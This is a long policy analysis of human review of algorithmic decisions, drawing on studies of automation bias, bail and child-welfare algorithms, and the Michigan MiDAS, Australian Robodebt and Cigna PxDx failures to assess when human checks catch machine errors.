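The reason two models make the same errors matters for choosing a remedy, but shared errors make the second model a weaker check whatever the reason. Suppose neither model ever errs on the easiest 80% of claims, and each errs half the time, independently, on the other 20%. Each is then wrong on 10% of all claims, and both are wrong on 5%. Difficulty fully explains why their errors coincide more often than chance, but the second model still catches only half of the first one's errors. It would catch 90% if its errors were spread evenly over all claims.

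Suppose the agency replaces the second model with an official who errs on 20% of claims, whether or not those claims are hard for the models. The official and the first model are both wrong on only 2% of claims, so the official exposes 80% of the first model's errors despite being wrong twice as often as the second model. But the agency has to investigate disagreements on 26% of claims instead of 10%.

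### How independent are human reviewers?

That example assumes that the claims that are hard for models are no harder than others for people, and there is little evidence on this. Kim and colleagues used human ratings as the right answers in the hiring test, so they could not measure the raters' mistakes. They cite Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that models' responses on creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. This suggests people bring more variety, but variety in creative work is not the same as making different errors about a benefit claim.

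There are two reasons to expect less independence than the example assumes. One is that the reviewer may have only the information the machine had. An official who cannot phone the claimant, ask for a document or meet anyone lacks most of the advantage Wanda Taylor had. They might still notice an odd case or a bad rule, but a second program could do much of the remaining work for less money.

Models often learn from past human decisions. Crootof and colleagues quote the law professor Aziz Huq, who warns that training data can "replicate the biases and blind spots of the individuals who created it". Suppose officials have long treated irregular earnings from self-employment as a sign of fraud, and the agency trains its model on their decisions. The model will probably reproduce this pattern, and an official from the same office who reviews its output will tend to agree with it. If the agency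 also measures accuracy against past decisions, it will count these mistakes as correct. An appeal body with different training, or the claimant, is more likely to object.

### Errors that need no person

Some errors are so regular that a simple program can catch them better than a reviewer can. In one background check, described in an opinion by the American appeals judge Rogers, an employer gave the data company LexisNexis an applicant's date of birth but not his middle name. The check matched the applicant, David Alan Smith, to a fraud conviction that belonged to David Oscar Smith. If the system had required a middle name and compared it with the court record, it could have rejected such a match every time, however busy the office was.

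NCLC's legal guide *FCRA Remedies When Criminal Records Lead to Rental Denials* describes how loose these searches can be. Some match an applicant called Robert with the records of people called Roberto, Roberta or Bob, or with anyone whose middle name is Robert. Others accept a birth date if only the month and year match, or if it falls within a one-year range.

Stricter matching has a cost as well. Tenant Tracker's search included Chantel Taylor as a possible alias, and some people with convictions do use other names. Each substitute for a human check therefore has its own gap:

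| Error | Non-human check | What the check would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chantel Taylor's convictions in Catherine Taylor's report | A rule that first names must match | Real convictions under an alias |
| David Oscar Smith's conviction in David Alan Smith's report | A rule that requires a middle name | Namesakes with the same middle name |
| The Illinois Catherine Taylor's convictions in the applicant's report | A data match on more identifiers, such as height and eye colour | Errors in records that lack those details |
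| A system that wrongly flags one group more often than another | A statistical audit that compares error rates | Which individual decisions are wrong, unless they are in the sample |

The last row covers errors that are hard to see when reviewing individual files. Suppose the welfare agency's system wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants in one group and 2% in another. No single file shows this, and an official who sees a few flagged claims a day will probably not notice it. An auditor who verifies 1,000 honest claimants from each group should expect to find about 40 wrongful flags in one and 20 in the other, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

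The auditor's figures would not explain the gap, though. It might come from a badly worded question on the form or from the past cases chosen for the training data, and someone would have to read the files and perhaps talk to the claimants to find out.

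## How often do reviewers catch machine errors, and what makes them better at it?

Wanda Taylor had the applicant in front of her and a few minutes to spare. Most reviewers have less to work with, and their performance is hard to measure because someone has to establish afterwards which of the machine's decisions were wrong. A computer fault in Pennsylvania accidentally made that possible.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

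When someone reports a family to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave the workers a program that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. The program labels the riskiest reports "mandatory" investigations, although a worker can still drop one if a supervisor agrees. Some of the scores were wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of real entries. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers had followed the displayed score or the correct one.

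The workers picked out many of the families whose risk the program had understated. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they ordered investigations for almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in that range whose risk had been understated, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

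Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. They dropped 43% of the reports labelled mandatory by mistake without investigating them, but they also dropped 34% of all reports labelled mandatory. If the corrected label were always right, workers would have caught a modest share of the mistaken labels and wrongly overridden a very large share of the correct ones. But the county expected workers to weigh the score against what the caller had told them, and a worker might have had a good reason to drop a report that deserved a high score.

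De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered a great deal that the workers could open the county's records and still see the missing entries there. The workers had also learned the job before the program arrived, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Because the fault was an accident, nobody could vary these conditions to test their effects. The fault also produced only one kind of error, in which the program misread data that the workers could read correctly.

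### Bail judges against their algorithm

A reviewer has a harder task when the machine is working as designed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The law lets them consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

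It is hard to tell whether those overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, and a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both assess risk equally well. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could use outcomes under more lenient judges to estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. To account for differences in leniency, they compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants.

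On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI advice, reports a sample of 62 judges, so the 10% who beat the algorithm were only about six people.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to other defendants' cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for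 a serious violent crime while on release, their release rates fell by roughly 12 percentage points, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

A call worker who noticed a missing entry was correcting a fact, whereas a bail judge who overrode a risk score was trying to predict better than a statistical model. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly distinguish diagnosis, which has a right answer that a person could in principle know, from predictions of how people will behave. Most benefit decisions depend on facts, such as whether a claimant earned the wages in the record, so a reviewer is better placed to correct a benefits system than to improve on a forecast of who will reoffend.

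Overrides can also change who is harmed by the remaining errors. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes two American examples. In Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, by contrast, a risk tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, and they prevented some of that harm by departing from its advice.

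### People and machines in experiments

Experiments can compare a person, a machine and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

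The combination beat people working alone by 0.64. But it fell short of whichever was better, the person or the machine, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which of the two that was. Where people were more accurate than the machine, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the machine was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the machine's own by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review used the same procedure and a machine of the same accuracy for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The results for the hotel reviews and the birds were very different:

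| Task | Machine alone | People alone | People who saw the machine's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% right | 69% right |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% right | 81% right | 90% right |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine, while people who are bad at it override the machine's good answers along with its bad ones.

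This is a problem for agencies, which usually buy a system because they believe it will be more accurate than their staff. Results varied widely around the average, though, and in nearly all the experiments a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's advice. Hardly any gave people and machines separate parts of the job. The experiments also predate the current generation of language models. If those models are more accurate than earlier ones, human review will make results worse on more tasks, unless the reviewer can find out something the model can't.

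### Forty-one oversight policies

Governments have mostly assumed that reviewers can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the policies rarely cited evidence that people could provide this oversight.

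Green argues that people mostly can't tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice. Officials follow bad advice, as when police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. They also reject good advice, as American judges have often done by detaining people whom a risk tool recommended releasing. Asking for more overrides doesn't help if people override the wrong cases. Green thinks an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent human correction should improve it or stop using it.

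Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions about defendants, where reviewers seem weakest, and he acknowledges that the Allegheny workers corrected many errors. His conclusion is therefore too sweeping when applied to factual mistakes that a reviewer can look up. But his main proposal doesn't depend on that conclusion. He wants agencies to show evidence that a particular form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. An agency that believes its reviewers are more like the Allegheny workers than the bail judges should be able to demonstrate it.

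### Why people follow a wrong answer

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In an early simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1992), pilots with an engine fire used an automated checklist that showed an instruction to shut down the wrong engine. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

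*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person doesn't look at easily available evidence against the machine, while in the strong form they look at it and follow the machine anyway. Suppose the welfare agency's system flags a claim for undeclared wages, and the file contains a letter in which the employer admits reporting the wages under the wrong name. An official with weak automation bias doesn't open the letter, while one with strong automation bias reads it and still stops the payment, perhaps thinking that the system must have more information.

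Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students wrote prescriptions with a simulated computer system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice increased errors of commission by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with no advice. One reason was that the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

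In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI. The experts gave up their own assessment for the AI's in 67 of 560 estimates. This improved 29 estimates but replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all estimates.

The experts may have been unsure of themselves and sensibly deferred to a tool with a good record, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person's confidence doesn't determine whether trusting the machine was justified. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the scoring system has little data on such applicants but accepts its high-risk label because it has usually been right. This looks like bias, since the officer had a specific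 reason to doubt the system. The pathologists' case is less clear. Deferring helped them almost as often as it hurt, and they couldn't know beforehand which it would do, so the 7% may include some reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

The two forms need different remedies. An agency can reduce the weak form by making the evidence easier to reach, or by making officials look at it. Neither change helps an official who has already read the letter. That official needs to know how the system goes wrong, for example that it can't detect wages reported under the wrong name.

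### Rare errors, hurry and blame

People have little reason to check a system that is usually right. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the system errs on 10% of claims, an official who checks every claim will find a mistake about every 100 minutes. If it errs on 1%, that rises to nearly 17 hours, and an official who approves claims unread will be right 99 times out of 100. Good experiences with a system also build trust in it, as Jovchevski and colleagues note, and people can come to trust it more than it deserves. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation leaves people to monitor the machine, which is the part of the job they are worst at.

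The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Time pressure didn't make the pathologists in Rosbach's study abandon correct assessments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors as automation bias if an unreasonable workload caused them. For example, if an agency gives an official only twenty seconds for each claim, the official's errors come from having too little time to review anything, not from bias.

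Blame may affect reviewers' decisions as much as time does. An official who follows a wrong score can blame the score, but one who overrides a correct score is solely responsible for the mistake. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations may have changed the judges' incentives as well as informing them, because they reduced the judges' liability for mistakes.

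*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) provides a similar hint. Judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants when the algorithm recommended it. The effect faded soon after the vote, and misconduct rates barely changed. Voters are more likely to hear about a judge releasing someone dangerous, which may make the news, than about a judge detaining someone needlessly.

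Doctors in the United States face pressure of this kind too. Those who prescribe against the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from controlled drugs, may be flagged as "overprescribers". Jovchevski and colleagues report that this can damage doctors' reputations and even lead to the loss of their licences. They treat such cases as a separate problem from automation bias, because a doctor might defer to the system without trusting it.

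Reviewers can also be punished for following the machine. Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that human oversight lets the people who chose a bad system blame the staff who operate it. A reviewer who could be punished for either agreeing or disagreeing with the machine may do whatever draws the least attention.

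### Deciding before seeing the answer

One remedy is to have reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. In Wang's mathematical model, blind voting prevented copying by design. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in a test on people that deciding first reduced over-reliance. But *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require this, so an agency that lets its staff choose will probably lose the benefit. Green, who is pessimistic about most remedies, lists this one as worth further study.

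Having officials decide before they see the machine's answer should work best against the weak form of automation bias, because they can't decide a claim without looking at the file. It offers less protection against the strong form. In 38 cases, the pathologists in Rosbach's study gave up correct assessments they had already made. An agency could record the first decision and ask for a reason whenever the official changes it. The official might have a good reason, such as having overlooked a document.

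Hiding the machine's answer means the official has to work through the whole case, which removes much of the saving from automation. The agency could limit the extra work by hiding the answer only in a random sample of cases, or only where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Evidence that a reviewer can check

Many policies call for systems to explain their recommendations to reviewers, but the results have been disappointing. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports an exception. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. For example, an official can do little with the explanation "unusual income pattern", but can check an explanation that points to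 line four of a payslip.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of help in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court's own check is often the only one. Its staff handle up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although a file averages about 55 pages and the law sets more than a dozen requirements.

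The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed amendment before judgment. The errors were in creditors' filings, not a machine's output, but they show how much a hurried human check can miss.

The team then built an assistant with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. For each of seven requirements, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the lines in the file that support its answer. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without, assigned at random. Students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement and took 25.9% less time, or about 13 seconds less.

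Accuracy improved most when students would otherwise have had to search many pages. Errors fell by 47% in checking the date of the last payment and by 62% in checking the charge-off balance, the amount the debtor owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Accuracy hardly changed when students only had to compare two amounts in known places.

The assistant was good by itself, which makes it harder to say what the students added. A simple average of the published figures for the seven requirements gives the following:

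| | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Students alone | 88.4% |
| Assistant alone | 92.7% |
| Students with the assistant | 93.7% |

The students improved on the assistant by about one percentage point, a difference that Worledge and colleagues did not find statistically significant. They corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. If they corrected more than half, they also changed roughly 3% or more of its right answers to wrong ones, according to the earlier formula for errors after review.

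The study tested students, and experienced court staff might use the assistant differently. The students had up to ten minutes a case instead of the court's four, and a checklist that isn't standard at the court. The study also lasted only four hours, and over months of use people might start to rely on the assistant too much or lose patience with it. When the ten minutes ran out, the website counted any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which may have hurt the unaided students, who were slower.

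There were too few of the most serious errors to draw firm conclusions about them. The share of fatal defects that students caught rose from 73% to 82%, but each group had only 11 such defects, so the rise reflects one more defect caught, nine instead of eight. The assistant was wrong on between 2% and 13% of cases, depending on the requirement, so the results can't show whether people would stay alert with a system that errs once in a thousand cases. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court itself.

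### Time and authority

In Los Angeles, a proper review might take more than three times as long as the court allows. The law students who prepared the answer key spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000. An agency could time a careful check of its own files and compare the result with its staffing. Extra time makes a real check possible but doesn't guarantee one, since the pathologists gave up correct assessments just as often when nobody hurried them.

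Reviewers also need to be able to reverse a decision without it counting against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this among its principles for designing oversight, and warns about targets for the number of cases an official completes. If an override takes fifteen minutes and an approval takes one, each override makes it harder for an official to meet a daily quota.

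Some agencies require written reasons or a supervisor's approval to override the machine but not to agree with it. The Allegheny workers faced such a rule and still dropped about a third of the reports labelled mandatory. But the rule makes agreement easier, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that even a little extra effort discourages corrections. An agency that wants written reasons could ask for a sentence whether the official agrees or overrides, naming the document the official relied on.

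The bail judges had full authority to override the algorithm, but most of them made decisions less accurate when they used it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every judge. The best judges should keep their discretion, while most of the others might do better to follow the algorithm. To apply this, an agency would first have to know which of its reviewers are good.

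### Test errors and logs

An agency can measure how often its officials catch machine errors by planting some. It takes closed cases with known answers, changes some of the system's decisions from right to wrong, and mixes the files into the ordinary queue. If an official corrects 60 of 100 planted errors, the agency can be fairly confident that the official's catch rate for errors of that kind is between 50% and 70%. If the official corrects 12 of 20, the range is about 40% to 80%. The agency also has to include files where the system was right, or it will reward officials who overturn everything.

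Planting errors might make reviewers better at catching mistakes, as well as measure how many they catch. If 1% of the system's real decisions are wrong and the agency plants errors in another 2% of the queue, officials will come across mistakes three times as often, which gives them more reason to look. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with cases that are known to be wrong, but offers this as a principle rather than a trial result. Officials may learn to recognise crude planted errors, and the agency can't plant the errors that matter most, which are those nobody there has thought of.

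A log of real decisions avoids that problem, provided it records the right things. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes that a log should separate machine errors that the reviewer corrected, machine errors that the reviewer accepted, right answers that the reviewer changed needlessly, and unclear cases that went to someone else. Lonkar offers no data on how well this works, but it is easy to see what a simpler log would hide. Suppose two officials each review 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50:

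| | Official A | Official B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine errors caught | 40 | 10 |
| Machine errors missed | 10 | 40 |
| Errors introduced | 10 | 40 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 80 |

A log that only counts overrides doesn't distinguish A from B, although A removes more than half of the errors and B adds 30 to the original 50. The best and worst bail judges also overrode the algorithm about equally often. Guidance that treats frequent disagreement as a sign of meaningful review could therefore reward the wrong officials.

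Filling in the table requires knowing the right answers. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students assess each case independently and took the majority view. An agency could do the same for a random sample, as long as the assessors don't see what the machine or the official decided. This works for facts that are in the file or that someone can look up. It works much less well for predictions, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant or a rejected borrower would have done.

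## What happened where human checks were removed?

In three well-documented cases, an organisation took its reviewers out of a decision or left them nothing to review. Michigan did this with unemployment fraud, Australia with welfare debts, and the health insurer Cigna with small medical bills. These cases are evidence of how a fault spreads when nobody is in a position to stop it. They can't show how often automation fails, because they are well documented only as a result of going badly, and an unreviewed program that works well attracts no inquiry. Estimating a failure rate would require listing every organisation that removed a human check and counting how many got into trouble.

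### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs and penalises those who obtain them by fraud. Staff used to make the fraud findings, but reluctantly, because they thought the consequences too harsh. The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, wanted to change that attitude, but they also advised that a new computer system should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. The agency instead built the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide fraud cases by itself. The system went live in October 2013.

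In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how MiDAS handled discrepancies between employers' wage records and claims. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, to be answered within 10 days online or 14 on paper. If the claimant didn't answer, the agency's rules treated the silence as intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS usually issued its findings at night, with a demand for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, collection began, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

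Intent separates fraud from a mistake, and MiDAS had no means of assessing it. Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued, admitted misreporting her wages but said it was an accident. The questionnaire went to an address where she no longer lived. In her file, decisions made between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., each in a few seconds, are labeled "batch", which marked an automatic step. The agency billed her $32,748, about 70% of it in penalties. She later admitted fraud in a court settlement and agreed to pay about $6,800.

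The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. By then claimants had sued, and their advocates had complained for some time. In early 2016 the state's auditor reported that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The agency then reviewed its old cases, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results for the findings that nobody had appealed.

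| | Decided by MiDAS alone | Started by MiDAS, then referred to an investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier stage of the review that covered about 22,000 cases handled only by computer. In most reversals, the agency had overpaid the claimant, but the claimant hadn't intended to commit fraud. The typical error was therefore to accuse the claimant of fraud and impose a penalty, which could be far larger than the debt.

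### What did Michigan's investigators add?

The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so human review may not explain all of the fall from 85% to 44%. If the two groups had started out alike, with 85 wrong findings in every 100, investigators would have had to remove about 73 of those 85 (86%), and no correct findings, to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%. That would be remarkable for people who, according to the district court, applied the same decision rules as the program. It seems more likely that the cases referred to investigators were stronger to begin with.

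The 44% error rate was very high even though staff were involved. The agency's earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains much of it. By then the agency had reversed 47.5% of the staff-involved findings it had reviewed, and 72% of those reversals were due to a calculation error. Employers reported one wage total for each quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $400 in each of the thirteen weeks, including nine in which they might have claimed benefits. CSG had recommended this method for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant provided credible figures. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed it as a way to establish that a claimant had worked.

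This was a common-cause failure, since the investigator and the program relied on the same average. Without those reversals, the rate for staff-involved findings would have been about 13%. Some of the affected claimants may still have been guilty, because the agency reversed these findings whenever the employer didn't supply weekly wages, and many employers didn't.

A reversal rate also leaves out flagged claims that investigators looked at and dropped, because those claims produced no fraud finding to review later. Michigan's figures therefore give the share of findings that got past the staff and were wrong, but not the share of wrong flags the staff caught or how often they wrongly cleared someone.

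The people affected waited years for compensation. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. By that October the state had agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that just over 3,000 people share the money, but the agency's review covered 49,910 people. The agency had separately promised refunds of more than $20.8 million.

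Claimants had less success in a federal lawsuit. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit appeals court granted immunity to two agency supervisors. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything, and no earlier case had clearly established that this was inadequate. The court did not decide whether the forms were constitutional, and claims against two contractors were still pending. Michigan law now requires a person to verify a fraud finding.

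### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services also spread income over time, but over a whole year. It paid benefits to people who had to report their income every fortnight. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, it compared those reports with yearly figures from the tax office. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the department divided the year's income by 26 and raised a debt if the result didn't match what the person had reported.

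Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the second half. Their income over the whole year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would count A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$13,000 in all.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported, in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia, that the department had previously used averages only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their actual earnings. Compliance officers were involved in that work. Robodebt applied the average automatically unless the recipient provided other information and the department accepted it. The department expected most cases to run entirely online, and its predicted savings depended on involving fewer officers, or preferably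 none.

Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran in various forms until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays these benefits. About 526,000 people received debt notices. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving the notices.

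Reviewers also could not have fixed the scheme's legal problem, because raising a debt from averages alone was against the law even if an officer did it by hand. In November 2014, before the pilot started, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". LSJ, a journal for lawyers, reports that the commission found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services at the time.

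The Robodebt debts were wrong because the department relied on average income, while the removal of its officers does more to explain why there were so many. Officers who had to contact each person could have handled far fewer cases, and some of those people would have explained when they had actually worked. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* includes a lawyer's summary of the commission's main message, that there should have been a human in the loop, but this is only partly right. Officers told to rely on averages would have raised the same unlawful debts more slowly. A program that asked for payslips and dropped the case when it had no fortnightly figures might have been lawful without any officer.

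The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, gives November 2019 as the date of the decision to stop raising debts solely from averages. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful, and those affected brought a class action. The royal commission reported in July 2023, and the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The government also said it had created thousands of public service jobs to put people back into the work. A later inquiry found that twelve officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. According to SBS News, they included two former heads of the department, who had breached it 12 and 13 times.

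### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many American states require a health insurer's own doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a nurse ordinarily screened the claim and a doctor, called a medical director, reviewed it. A denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Paying for a cheap test without review cost less, so Cigna often did that.

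More than a decade before the investigation, Cigna introduced a system later called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company listed which tests it would accept for which illnesses. When a claim didn't match the list, the system flagged it for denial, and a medical director signed the denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they signed without opening patients' files, and one said 50 claims took 10 seconds. According to internal records, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

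If those accounts are accurate, every denial letter had a doctor's signature on it, but nobody had examined the claim. PxDx didn't always replace an existing review, though. In 2014 Cigna was automatically paying for a certain nerve test. It estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. For tests like this one, Cigna switched from automatic payment to automatic denial without adding the review that the law requires only for denials.

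ProPublica's records show how many claims were denied but not how many of the denials were wrong. Some were presumably right, since the designers wanted to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to reject. One wrong denial involved Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only a test could have found one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Since the second doctor looked at the case and still got it wrong, a real review at the start might not have prevented the denial.

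Cigna disputes this account, calling the claim that its doctors reject cases without examining them "incorrect". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and doesn't deny anyone care, because it runs after treatment. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said the system used neither AI nor an algorithm and was standard in the industry.

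The investigation led to inquiries by a congressional committee and state and federal regulators, according to Healthcare Dive. Patients sued in several courts. The California plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) repeats the 1.2-second figure but takes it from ProPublica, so it is not independent confirmation. A judge in that case has given Cigna a partial win, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A plaintiff in Connecticut withdrew her suit.

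### How one fault reaches everyone

Officials misread rules too, but usually not all in the same way. If the imaginary welfare agency has 20 officials and one treats every unanswered letter as proof of fraud, about 5% of claimants are at risk, and that official's fraud rate will stand out. If the agency writes the same mistake into its program, every claimant is at risk and the agency has no other fraud rate to compare with the program's. Landau thought lean organisations would lack such a second answer.

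Reviewers can also notice patterns by talking to the people affected. A compliance officer who phoned a few dozen Australians about their averaged income would soon have heard several say that they had worked for only part of the year. An officer who never opens the file can't notice this pattern, and neither can a doctor who signs 50 denials at a time. But managers also have to act on what reviewers notice. The royal commission heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions about whether Robodebt was legal, and the commission warned in its report about projects in which "concerns are suppressed". More reviewers would have helped little if their managers had ignored or suppressed their concerns too.

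With no official to make enquiries, the affected person had to disprove the finding, often with evidence that someone else held. Michigan claimants needed weekly wage records from their former employers, which the agency itself often had difficulty getting during its review. Robodebt checked for overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person the department contacted in 2016 might have needed five-year-old payslips.

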